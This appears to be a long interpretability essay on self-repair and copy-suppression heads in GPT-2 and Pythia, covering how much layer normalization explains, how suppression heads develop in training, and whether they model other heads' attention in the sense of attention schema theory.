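Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of normalization at around 30%, but they apply this figure to two different quantities. In their results it is 30% of the ablated head's direct effect, while in their introduction and discussion it is up to 30% of the self-repair. These can differ a lot. For example, if a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and self-repair restores 0.6, with 0.3 coming from normalization, then normalization accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

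The calculation itself supports the direct-effect version. It goes as follows:

1. Ablate a head and measure the self-repair on each token.
2. Subtract the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers. Attribute the remainder to the final normalization.
3. Divide the remainder by the head's original direct effect on that token.
4. Keep only the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect is highest, set negative percentages to 0% and percentages above 100% to 100%, and average.

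The last step affects the answer considerably. Here is what the formula gives for different heads if the logit is 12 and the ratio is 1.02 each time:

| Lost direct effect | Change in logit | Repaired by rescaling | Share of direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.14 | 0.24 | 238% |
| 0.5 | −0.27 | 0.23 | 46% |
| 1.0 | −0.78 | 0.22 | 22% |
| 4.0 | −3.84 | 0.16 | 4% |

The amount repaired hardly changes, but the share falls from 238% to 4%. In practice, a head with a larger effect probably also changes the length of the stream more, which would narrow the range. The average share in the table is about 78%, or 43% if the first row counts as 100%. Averages over real text are far less stable because most heads have almost no direct effect on most tokens, and dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any value. When Rushing and Nanda averaged over all tokens without a cap, the results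 were too extreme to use.

Selecting the top 2% of tokens removes most of the tiny denominators, but it also favors tokens on which the head is likely to agree with the rest of the model, and the stream should shrink most on those tokens. The cap limits the cases where rescaling added more than the head had contributed, and it also hides the cases where rescaling made the loss worse.

Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that, because of the cap, the 30% could partly reflect how often rescaling outweighs the head's direct effect. If rescaling outweighed the direct effect on 30% of tokens and contributed nothing on the others, the capped average would be exactly 30%. They treat the figure as an indication that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate, and it varies widely between heads.

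The 30% also covers only the last normalization step. Every layer after the ablated head normalizes the residual stream before reading it, so the ablation can rescale those inputs too. If a later head's output changes as a result, the calculation attributes the change to that head.

### Why the 30% and the 39% don't combine

This 30% and the 39% that McDougall and colleagues credit to the negative heads are percentages of different things, so adding them does not show that about 70% of self-repair has an explanation. Subtracting one from the other, as if normalization were part of the negative heads' share, would be just as wrong.

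The 39% is a share of the changes in later components' contributions to a logit difference on one task, and that total excludes normalization. The 30% is a fraction of one head's direct effect on one logit, averaged over selected tokens of ordinary text and over many heads in several models.

Combining them properly requires knowing $n$, normalization's share of the total repair in the name-mover experiment. The negative heads' share of the total would then be $39\% \times (1 - n)$. No one seems to have measured $n$ for GPT-2 Small. By Gupta and colleagues' figures, normalization accounts for about 14% of the repair in GPT-2 XL. If GPT-2 Small were similar, the negative heads' share would be about 33%.

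*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a rough upper limit on the effect of the final normalization. It repeated the removal of the three name movers from GPT-2 Small, and the logit difference on its sentences fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. If the removal shortened the final residual stream by 10%, twice what Rushing and Nanda report for a single last-layer head, the logit difference would have been 10% lower with the normalization factor from before the removal. The final normalization would therefore account for about 0.23. The backup heads' direct contribution rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. Rescaling could add that much only if the stream lost almost half its length.

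### Which experiments held the factor fixed

Freezing the normalization factor at its value from the normal run can rule out rescaling as the explanation. Rushing and Nanda recommend this, or at least avoiding zero ablation. But freezing divides the changed stream by a factor computed from the original one, which gives the normalized vector an unusual length. It controls for rescaling but doesn't make the ablation more natural.

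McDougall and colleagues used this control in some of their experiments, but their description of the 39% measurement doesn't mention it. If they used each run's own factor, the error is probably small. With a ratio of 1.02, an unchanged head that lowers the logit difference by 0.9 would appear to lower it by 0.918.

They did freeze the scaling factor in the experiment suggesting that most backup heads hardly depend on the unembedding direction of "Mary", so rescaling can't explain that result. It also can't explain why amplifying head 9.9's output draws the negative heads' attention to "Mary", because that happened whether or not they froze the factor, and whether they added the signal before or after normalization.

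Rescaling should make the negative heads suppress "Mary" more after an ablation. If the stream that head 10.7 reads is shorter, layer normalization divides it by a smaller number, and whatever still predicts "Mary" has more influence on the head's query. But without the name movers' signal, 10.7 loses nearly all of its preference for "Mary", so the weaker suppression comes from the missing signal, despite any rescaling.

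The Hydra measurements are harder to classify because the paper's wording is unclear about which normalization factor was used in the ablated runs. McGrath and colleagues fixed the factor when they measured each layer's direct effect, so that the layers' contributions would add up, and their definition uses the factor from the intact model. If they applied it to the ablated runs too, the roughly 70% of the loss that later layers restored at middle depths excludes the final rescaling, and the full recovery may have been somewhat larger. If each ablated run used its own factor, later layers would seem to contribute slightly more even where their outputs hadn't changed. In either case, the sum includes only layers after the ablation, so it leaves out the rescaling of what earlier layers wrote.

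### What remains when the factor is frozen

Gong and colleagues provide the most direct test of freezing on the Mary and John task. Their method looks for heads that become more important once the name movers are gone:

1. Ablate a candidate head in the normal model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the three name movers, then ablate the candidate as well, and measure the further change.
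3. Score the candidate by how much larger the change was the second time.

They scored 141 heads, including the eight that Wang and colleagues had labeled as backups. In 94.1% of pairs made up of one labeled backup and one other head, the backup has the higher score.

A head could get a high score even if its output hasn't changed. Removing the name movers makes the residual stream shorter, so after layer normalization the same output has a larger effect on the logits. To rule this out, Gong and colleagues repeated the test with the normalization factors fixed at their normal values. The backup heads kept about 80% of their increase, while the average change for the other heads fell below zero. The method also separated the two groups better, at 98.3%.

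So rescaling added noise by making heads that weren't backups look more important, and it inflated the backup heads' increase by about a fifth. The score squares the changes in the logits and covers the whole vocabulary, so that fifth isn't a share of the repaired logits. Some of the other heads' drop below zero may come from the negative heads, which have less to suppress without the name movers, but Gong and colleagues don't break the average down by head.

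They also checked whether any equally damaging ablation would have exposed the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they took the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When they ablated these sets, the backup heads came out ahead only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. If general disruption or a shorter residual stream vector were enough to make the backup heads stand out, they should have come out ahead more often.

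Finally, they ablated the name movers while holding the eight backup heads at their normal outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Rescaling can't account for this drop, because they blocked a change in the heads' own outputs.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports a much smaller role for normalization in its four larger models. When the experimenters weakened or reversed the true-or-false signal, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. This is compatible with the 30% figure because reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, and the experiment measured the logit gap between "true" and "false" words, which shared rescaling affects less than it affects a single logit.

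The same experiment gives a reason to reject the rescaling explanation without relying on any percentage. As the experimenters reversed the signal more strongly, the most closely studied opposing component in each of the four models went from working against the correct verdict to supporting it. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, one neuron's contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9. The final normalization divides every contribution by the same positive number, so it can change a contribution's size but not its sign.

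Normalization could also encourage models to learn erasure during training. Freezing the normalization factor in a finished model can't reveal this. Most models normalize the stream before each layer reads it, so the layer's input doesn't reflect the stream's magnitude. Layers might therefore write too much, and later layers might correct the excess. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that layers tend to correct the layer just before them, and concludes that this effect of normalization isn't enough to explain it. OLMo 2, which normalizes what its layers write instead of what they read, shows the same pattern. The pattern is more pronounced in Gemma 2, which normalizes both.

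## Why do such heads form, and do other models have them?

Training gave GPT-2 Small a late head that lowers earlier layers' predictions of repeated words, although it could have made those layers predict the words less strongly in the first place. McDougall and colleagues suggest three possible reasons, all of which they call speculative: the head reduces overconfidence, corrects naive copying, or offsets a side effect of the way GPT-2 encodes tokens. They also warn that a head may form for one reason and later become useful for another. For example, head 10.7 lowers the prediction of "prison" when it attends to "prisons", but it may have learned to do this long after it formed.

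### Overconfidence

To test whether negative heads help a model hedge, as Wang and colleagues had guessed, McDougall and colleagues measured the entropy of GPT-2 Small's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_t \pi_t \log \pi_t,$$

where $\pi_t$ is the probability of token $t$. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. They calculated it with and without each head's direct contribution to the logits. Most heads lower the entropy. Head 10.7 raises it the most, and negative heads 11.10 and 8.10 also raise it noticeably.

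They also measured calibration. A model is well calibrated at the 70% level if 70% of the tokens it gives that probability turn out to be right, and overconfident if only 60% do. Their overconfidence score is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for a model that is always certain. Most heads raise GPT-2 Small's score, while head 10.7 lowers it more than any other head.

The paper adds that removing head 10.7's direct effect changes the model from overconfident to underconfident. This must be a mistake, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. Presumably GPT-2 Small is slightly underconfident with the head and overconfident without it.

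These results are weaker evidence for hedging than they look, because any head that lowers the probability of the most likely token will usually flatten the distribution, regardless of why it formed. McDougall and colleagues accept that the effect on calibration may be incidental.

Head 10.7 also makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better, which is consistent with hedging. A hedge should raise the loss slightly when the favored token is right and lower it by more when that token is wrong. Head 8.10 fits this pattern even better, since it makes most predictions worse and still lowers the average loss.

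A more direct test would be to examine the cases where a negative head helps most, ideally just as the head is forming. If the head forms to prevent overconfidence, the model should in these cases be giving the wrong token such a high probability that more confidence would gain the model almost nothing. McDougall and colleagues propose this test but don't report running it.

Suppression can also make a model more confident. In the small model from *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, one head copies numbers and another suppresses them. Mean-ablating the suppressing head did not change sorting accuracy, but it slightly raised the loss and made the model's predictions less certain. The paper suggests that copy suppression adjusts confidence in whichever direction lowers the loss. It would therefore make GPT-2, which is often wrong, less confident, and the sorting model, which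 is nearly always right, more confident. This is plausible, but the sorting model's two heads run in parallel, so the suppressing head may not be doing the same job as head 10.7.

### Naive copying

Most words become more likely to appear in a text once they have appeared in it. A model can therefore lower its loss early in training by predicting that words will recur. This crude rule fails in sentences like "All's fair in love and", and a later head could learn to correct it. McDougall and colleagues proposed checking checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, to see whether negative heads form at the same time as copying heads.

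Two groups have since run versions of this test on Pythia, whose developers released 154 checkpoints for each model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) scored the heads in each checkpoint's circuit for the Mary and John task. Name movers emerged after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, regardless of model size. Copy suppression heads emerged over the same period, though at varying speeds and strengths. The copying theory predicts this, but the paper added up the scores of all the heads of each type, which makes it hard to see whether one type came first.

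Dahiya and Blondin (2026) looked more closely at that period in *Copying Before Suppression* and found that copying comes first. Early in training, Pythia models go through a phase in which they tend to give "John" a higher logit than "Mary". At its worst, after 2,000 training steps (about 4 billion tokens), Pythia-160M gave the right name the higher logit in only 32% of sentences, well below chance. Nine other training runs of the same model, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, went through the same phase.

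To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin selected 21 heads that seemed to favor the repeated name and replaced their outputs with averages from sentences in which no name repeats. This raised the logit difference by 0.80. When they changed only the name that these heads read at the first "John", the heads promoted the substituted name instead. So the heads were copying a name from the text, which made the model's answer worse.

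They also identified the head that contributes most to the right answer in the fully trained model, 8.9, and traced it back through training:

| Training step | Attention to the second "John" | Output along the unembedding direction of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

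The head did almost nothing when the model was at its worst, and 1,000 steps later most of its attention was on "John". When Dahiya and Blondin multiplied the early head's output by 16, the model still preferred the wrong name, so the early head was not just a weaker form of the later one. When they replaced only that head's weights with the fully trained ones, the early model's logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which closed 35% of the gap between the early and final models. The same transplant closed 68% of the gap in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11%.

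While the model got worse at this task, its loss on ordinary text kept falling, as we would expect if copying is a useful rule overall but fails on sentences like these.

When the suppressing head began to form, the model also had hardly any excess confidence to correct in this task. At the worst point, it gave "John" an average probability of only 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, and in nearly 99% of sentences its top prediction was neither name. The head may have had more to correct in other kinds of text, where copying could have produced much stronger predictions.

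The order alone doesn't show that copying causes suppression to develop. Dahiya and Blondin point out that suppression may become useful only once something promotes the repeated name, but that the training data could also produce this order for other reasons. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an experiment during training, such as delaying the copying heads and checking whether the suppressing head also develops later.

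In the list-sorting model, both heads start out copying. When the numbers in the training lists are close together, one head gradually copies fewer of them and eventually switches to suppression. So copying comes first in this model too, even though the suppressing head can't read the copying head's output.

Whether that model develops suppression depends on its training data. Among datasets with similar average gaps between neighboring numbers, those with the least varied gaps leave one head almost switched off. With more variation, that head suppresses, and with still more, the two heads divide the numbers between them. The paper's explanation is that training penalizes large weights, so when one head can do nearly all the sorting, the other shrinks until it makes only small corrections. If something similar happens in language models, a suppressing head could be a way to use spare capacity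 with only small weights, and it need not form in response to any particular error.

Dahiya and Blondin also did not test whether head 8.9 uses the copying heads' output. It could instead be responding to "John" occurring twice. When they replaced the first MLP layer's output with its output on a sentence without a repeated name, the fully trained head's attention to the second "John" fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Almost none of this influence reached the head directly, so other components, possibly including the copying heads, must pass it on. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia-160M's copy suppression heads, unlike its name movers, don't rely on the S-inhibition heads. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, Pythia's suppressing heads suppressed less when they lost direct input from the copying heads. Nobody seems to have combined these tests on one head and followed it through training.

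### Tied embeddings and dropout

GPT-2 has tied embeddings, which means that it encodes and scores each token with the same vector. Suppose the current token is $t$, with vector $w_t$. Leaving out its position and the normalization factor, the starting vector adds

$$w_t \cdot w_t = |w_t|^2$$

to the logit of $t$ itself. This is always positive, and usually larger than what the starting vector adds to other tokens. Unless another component cancels it, the model is therefore biased toward repeating the word it has just read, as in "love love". Negative heads might form to remove this bias.

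McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in Pythia, which does not tie its embeddings, so the bias can't be the whole explanation. But the suppression was weaker in Pythia, and the strongest negative heads they found were in GPT-2 Small and Stanford's retrained versions of GPT-2, all of which have tied embeddings.

The bias also doesn't match what head 10.7 does in the finished model. A head that cancels the bias would attend to the current token, but 10.7 is most useful when it attends to earlier words, such as "Adobe" in the sentence about passwords. The bias could still explain how the head started. McDougall and colleagues suggest checking whether negative heads mostly attend to the current token early in training.

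We can't settle this with Dahiya and Blondin's data, although they studied two of the Stanford models, because they measured the effect on the two names when the current token was "to". A head that was suppressing "to" instead of a name would have looked inactive.

Head 10.7 does not suppress function words such as "of" and "the", but all of McDougall and colleagues' theories predict this exception, so it doesn't help us choose between them either. These words have short vectors, which keep both the repetition bias and the risk of overconfidence small, and copying them in earlier layers has little benefit.

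Dropout, a training method that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero, is another possible cause. It discourages the network from relying too much on any one component, and Wang and colleagues suspected that it explained GPT-2's backup heads. It might also favor suppression that adjusts to its input, because a head that always subtracted the same amount would subtract too much whenever dropout had weakened the copying heads.

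But both behaviors can arise without dropout. McGrath and colleagues found both in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without it, and the Pythia models with copy suppression also had no dropout. Dropout could still make suppression stronger. GPT-2 has stronger negative heads than Pythia, but the models differ in both dropout and tied embeddings, so comparing them can't show which difference, if either, is responsible. Testing this would require training models that differ in only one of the two.

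### Iterative inference

More broadly, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber proposed in 2017 that successive layers in some networks refine the same estimate instead of computing something new each time. Transformers seem to work partly this way, since their intermediate predictions, read with the logit lens, often move gradually toward the final one.

In an idealized version, each layer moves the residual stream a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the way toward a target $r^*$:

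$$r_{l+1} = r_l + \eta\,(r^* - r_l).$$

If an ablation adds an error $\delta$ to the stream, only $(1-\eta)\delta$ remains after the next layer. With $\eta = 0.2$, five layers would remove about two-thirds of the error. The same rule would produce both backup and suppression, because later layers would add to a prediction that was too weak and subtract from one that was too strong.

Rushing and Nanda consider this theory as an explanation of self-repair. They found some support for it in heads they call self-repressing, which write less of their usual output if the residual stream already contains it. The finding that layers often correct the layer just before them is also consistent with the theory.

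Induction heads are a problem for the theory that every layer corrects the running guess, because the model doesn't seem to compensate when they are ablated. We would also expect some repair if negative heads lower induction heads' predictions, because removing an induction head should then reduce the suppression. The effect may be too small to notice, or the models that Rushing and Nanda tested may not suppress these predictions much.

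Iterative inference also doesn't explain why GPT-2 Small concentrates so much suppression in one head. The formula would work equally well if every component made a small correction. At most, the theory explains why correction is common. We would still need something like naive copying to explain why head 10.7 specializes in words that already appear in the text.

### Anti-induction heads

Before the work on copy suppression, researchers at Anthropic had noticed anti-induction heads. After "Barack Obama … Barack", induction and anti-induction heads both attend to "Obama", but induction heads raise its logit and anti-induction heads lower it.

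McDougall and colleagues suspected that these were copy suppression heads. They scored heads from several models on how much each suppresses the correct next token in a repeated sequence of random tokens, and on how much it suppresses "Mary" in the Mary and John task. The two scores were strongly correlated among heads where both were positive, and GPT-2 Small's head 10.7 scored highest on both.

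This agrees with Wang and colleagues' test on random tokens. But the correlation covers only heads that behave negatively on both tests, so it can't show how often a head that suppresses in one setting copies in the other.

### GPT-2 Medium, Pythia and Llama

In GPT-2 Medium, McDougall and colleagues repeated the weight test for whether a head attends to predicted tokens. The two heads that stood out most were among the three most negative on the Mary and John task. This is good evidence that the attention step exists in a second model, because the test uses only the weights and no data from the task. The test doesn't show how much of these heads' behavior is copy suppression, and the third negative head's attention may work differently.

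A suppressing head can also help the model reach the right answer. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* describes a negative head in GPT-2 Medium, 19.1, that suppresses the repeated name and so helps the model choose "Mary". Tigges and colleagues found the same in Pythia. They explain that both names are already strong predictions by the time the suppressing heads read the residual stream, and that the heads suppress the one that occurs more often. In GPT-2 Small, the name movers have mostly promoted "Mary" by then, so the suppressing heads follow the same general rule and suppress "Mary".

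This means that a search for heads that hurt performance will miss some copy suppression heads. A search for heads that help can wrongly include other kinds of heads. Dahiya and Blondin selected their "suppressing" heads by how much the model's preference for the right name fell without them, and a name mover could pass that test. They confirmed that the selected heads in the three main Pythia models attend to the repeated name and write against it, but they describe no such check for the two Stanford GPT-2 models. The heads they selected there had almost no effect at step 1,500 and a large one by the end of training, but a name mover that developed late would show the same pattern.

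In Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Tigges and colleagues found that name movers and copy suppression heads together account for more than 70% of the direct effect on the answer. They also found that this share stays fairly stable once the circuit has formed. Individual heads can still change roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped being one after 30 billion.

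Evidence from Llama is much weaker. *Copy Suppression* repeatedly found heads there whose OV circuits had mostly negative eigenvalues, which suggests that they suppress the tokens they attend to. But unembedding directions did not describe any other head's output as well as they described 10.7's. Suppression heads in larger models may represent tokens differently or do several jobs at once.

Neurons can suppress predictions too. McDougall and colleagues cite two 2023 studies that found suppression neurons, and Rushing and Nanda found neurons in Pythia and Llama that lower the scores of correct tokens. But neurons can't attend to an earlier word, so they can't carry out copy suppression by themselves.

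### Newer models

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) provides some evidence from Gemma 3, a more recent family of open-weight models from Google. It studied how a model changes its answer when a question is negated, and identified five heads in the 12-billion-parameter version that seemed to suppress the original answer. The experimenters ran the negated prompts but restored these heads' outputs at the last token to their values from the prompts without negation. This undid 21.4% of the shift between the two answers, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of heads in the same layers. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the figures were 29.5% for five separately selected heads and 12.0% for random heads.

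Head 31.13 in the larger model looks somewhat like a copy suppression head. Restoring only what it takes from the answer's own tokens made the original answer about 14% more likely and the alternative about 3% less likely. So under negation, this head reads the answer in the text and makes it less likely. But the experiment compares negated and ordinary prompts, and doesn't test whether the head responds to an answer because earlier layers predict it, so the head could instead be responding to the word "not".

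GPT-2 Small appears to be the only model in which researchers have both shown the whole mechanism and measured how much of a head's behavior it explains in ordinary text. In this mechanism, an earlier prediction attracts the head's attention, and the head then suppresses that prediction. Even in GPT-2 Small, part of what attracts head 10.7's attention is unknown. Pythia is the best candidate for a second case, since separate experiments have shown that its suppressing heads respond to copying heads, lower the scores of names, and develop after copying does.

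## What would count as a predictive model of other heads' attention?

The negative heads react to what earlier heads have written, but a head can react to another head's output without a model of where that head attends. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory describes what a model of attention would have to do. It is mainly a theory of consciousness, but one can separately test its account of how a system controls attention.

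### A model of one's own attention

According to the theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, the attention schema, and uses it to help control that attention. The brain controls movement in a similar way, using a rough model of the body's posture and limb positions. The attention schema represents what attention is on and how it tends to shift, but not the neural machinery behind it.

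On this theory, awareness is the content of the model. You experience seeing an apple if your schema represents you as attending to one. The theory also explains why experience seems mysterious. The schema leaves out the mechanism of attention, so it seems to people that they grasp the apple directly, without any physical process.

*Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) separates the claim that an attention schema helps control attention from the claim that it explains awareness. If the first claim is right, a person can attend to something without being aware of it, but will have less control over that attention. Evidence for this would not establish the second claim. Only the claim about control matters for attention heads. Even if one head modeled another's attention, it would not follow that GPT-2 Small is aware of anything.

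### How researchers apply the theory to language models

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, turn several theories of consciousness into a list of properties to look for in AI systems. The property they take from attention schema theory is "a predictive model representing and enabling control over the current state of attention". They treat each property as evidence, not proof, and assume that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness.

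They include prediction because it lets a mind anticipate how its attention would shift if something changed, and adjust beforehand. For example, someone who expects a distraction during an important task can prepare for it.

Assessments from 2026 disagree about whether language models have anything like this. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) find no sign of it in the architecture. A transformer computes its attention weights in a single forward pass, and they see no model of that process influencing it. They qualify this with findings from interpretability research, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's separate internal representations of the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's. They compare these representations to a primitive form of the regulation that the theory describes, but the comparison is loose because the representations concern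 emotions, not attention.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, combine 13 perspectives on consciousness, including attention schema theory. They conclude that the evidence weighs against 2024 language models being conscious, though not decisively. The features they consider include self-modeling, which covers a system's model of its own capabilities, states and limitations. A system could model much of this without modeling its attention.

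Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues are more optimistic in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (2026). They cite recent findings that the largest language models can monitor and adjust their attention during a task. But they acknowledge that these findings depend on the models reporting honestly on themselves, and they call for tests of the internal mechanism.

### Four conditions for a model of attention

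The wording of Butlin and colleagues' indicator and their reasons for it suggest four conditions. A security guard watching a wall of camera screens and a supervisor directing the guard by radio can illustrate them.

A predictive model of another head's attention has to track where that head attends, not only what it outputs. A head's output can be the same whichever of two identical words it attended to. If the head switches from one "Mary" to another and its output stays the same, a state inside the network that tracks its attention should change, while a state that tracks only its output would not.

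The model must also carry information about attention that has not occurred yet, or that would occur under other conditions. The supervisor has this if they know that the guard will turn to the loading bay when its alarm rings. Knowing which screen the guard is watching now allows a fair guess about the next second, but only because attention often stays where it is, and a real prediction should do better than assuming that nothing will change.

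Transformers trivially meet this condition, because the residual streams at the start of a layer determine where every head in that layer will attend. To count as a model, a much smaller part of this information would have to summarize where the heads will attend, in a form that the network uses.

That use has to include controlling attention. A supervisor may predict a guard's every glance but, without a radio, be unable to direct any of them. Correcting the guard's log afterwards changes the results of the guard's attention without changing where the guard looked. In a network, an experimenter can test for control by altering the state and checking whether attention weights change. A head that reads an earlier head's output comes too late to change where that head attended, so it can only influence attention in later layers or at later positions in the text.

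Finally, the model must be able to be wrong, and its errors must cause matching errors in control. Butlin and colleagues note that an attention schema may misrepresent what attention is on. If the supervisor believes the guard is watching the gate when the guard is watching the car park, the supervisor doesn't call, and nobody watches the gate. The equivalent experiment would make the state indicate attention to one word while the head attends to another. If the state works as a model, the network should respond as if the head were attending to the indicated word. Normandale and colleagues propose a related test for large language models, which is to disturb an internal variable that seems to represent attention and check whether the language model's priorities and reports both shift as predicted.

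A simple controller could meet all four conditions. Let $a$ be the attention weight that a word would get without any intervention, $\hat a$ a prediction of that weight, and $g$ the desired weight. The controller adds $g - \hat a$, so the word ends up with

$$a + (g - \hat a) = g + (a - \hat a).$$

If the prediction is accurate, the word gets exactly the desired weight. Otherwise, the result is off by the same amount as the prediction. Suppose the desired weight is 0.7 and the word would get 0.4 without the controller. An accurate controller adds 0.3, but one that predicts 0.6 adds only 0.1, which leaves the word at 0.5.

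### Networks with a built-in attention schema

Several groups have added an attention schema to a neural network on purpose. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes an early test by Wilterson and Graziano, in which an artificial agent controlled its visual attention better with a model of that attention than without one. The ASTOUND project aimed to build a chatbot that could predict where its own attention and other people's would go next (*Awareness in robotics*, 2024).

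Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, trained teams of agents on two cooperative games, one about avoiding ghosts and one about cleaning a maze. They compared five designs, the simplest of which had only attention. The other four added a recurrent module, a network that carries information from one step to the next. This module came before or after attention, ran alongside it, or served as an attention schema.

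As a schema, the module has two outputs. One is a prediction $\hat o$ of the vector $o$ that the attention layer finally produces, which the module learns by minimizing

$$(\hat o - o)^2.$$

The other is a mask of zeros and ones, which switches off some attention scores and leaves the rest unchanged.

Agents with the schema did best, but Liu and colleagues call the advantage marginal and the results preliminary. Masking the attention scores worked better than masking the attention layer's output, masking the agent's choice of action, or using no mask. This suggests that controlling attention itself is useful, not just correcting its output.

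The mask meets the control condition by design. It is more doubtful that the module tracks attention, because it predicts attention's output vector rather than the weights used to compute it. A wrong prediction also needn't lead to a wrong mask, because the module produces them as separate outputs.

*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) adapts this design to a transformer that classifies images. The module receives the result of an initial round of attention, then predicts the final result and produces the mask that helps determine that result. The main task counted for 95% of the training objective and predicting attention for 5%.

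The networks first learned to tell apart two kinds of pictures, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. A "receiver" network then learned to judge whether a "sender" network's attention scores were real or scrambled, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

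Most of the benefit came from the sender's schema. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to predict its own attention also makes that attention more regular, and so easier for other networks to read. But the mask could also explain the result. It had already set some of the scores from senders with a schema to zero, and scrambling may be easier to spot in a pattern with such gaps. Training senders to predict their attention without masking it would help separate the two explanations.

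In another task, two networks colored the same image and earned less when they chose the same pixels. The average reward was 2.04 when both had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. The schema did not significantly affect how well the networks classified images. So the clearest benefits were in interpreting and working with other networks, although the theory says a schema should also help a network control its own attention.

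In *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025) gave their module more direct access to attention by feeding it the attention scores before the softmax turns them into weights. The module compresses the scores into a code drawn from a limited set of learned patterns, then reconstructs them from that code. The transformer adds the reconstruction to the original scores and computes its attention weights from the sum.

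The improvements varied widely. When the network did two tasks on the same images of dot clusters, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 96.7%. On a set of eye-disease images, the best version scored 83.46%, compared with 83.44% without the module. A version that received the task label at a different point scored 75.6%. Saxena and colleagues also added the module to the last layer of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Accuracy rose from 58.7% to 62.4% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On the five other language tasks, every gain was below one point out of 100.

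This module tracks routing more directly than Liu and colleagues' module, and its errors affect attention because the transformer adds the reconstruction to the scores. But it learns to reconstruct scores it has just received. Saxena and colleagues call this prediction, although the objective doesn't reward anticipating attention at the next step or under other conditions. The gains could come simply from compressing the current scores and filtering out noise.

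Even these purpose-built networks don't clearly meet all four conditions. A network would come closer if its ASAC module were trained to predict the next layer's attention scores and the prediction were used to adjust those scores.

### Does good control require a model?

Liu and colleagues justify their design with a result from control theory. The title of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper is "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." If this were true in a strong sense, showing that one head regulates another's attention well would be enough to show that the first head has a model of that attention.

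1. The state of the system and the response of the regulator together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which means that their entropy is as low as possible.
2. Suppose that the regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so this regulator is not the best possible one.
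3. For the best possible regulator, all the responses it makes to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Having more than one of them is unnecessary, so the simplest such regulator has a single response to each state.
4. Its response $r$ is then a function of the system's state $s$, or $r = f(s)$. Conant and Ashby count such a regulator as a model of the system.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the original good regulator theorem doesn't prove what its title states, because it covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

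Even where the theorem applies, a device counts as a model if it has just one response to each state of the system it regulates. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 °C and off otherwise is therefore a model of the room. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses this example against people who cite the theorem in support of machine consciousness, since nobody concludes that a thermostat is conscious. If the same response works in every state, a device that always gives that response also counts as a model.

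Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem, which applies to any system that can keep itself or its surroundings within given limits. An observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as new input arrives. But these beliefs depend partly on the observer's choices and may be trivial. The theorem therefore can't show that a head which regulates attention has an attention schema.

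A thermostat meets three of the four conditions, with temperature in place of attention. It tracks the temperature and helps control it. If sunlight warms the sensor, the thermostat responds as if the whole room were warm, and the room gets too cold. It fails only on prediction. A heating system that came on in the afternoon because of a forecast for a cold night would meet that condition. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older argument that reacting to errors is not enough for perfect control, because a regulator that kept the error at zero would lose the information it needs to keep the error there.

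## Do the negative heads have such a model?

The negative heads probably don't have such a model. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 respond to what the name movers write, but no experiment shows that they represent where the name movers attend, and they run too late to change that attention. Nobody seems to have compared these heads with an attention schema, so this assessment combines experiments on GPT-2's heads with work on attention schema theory.

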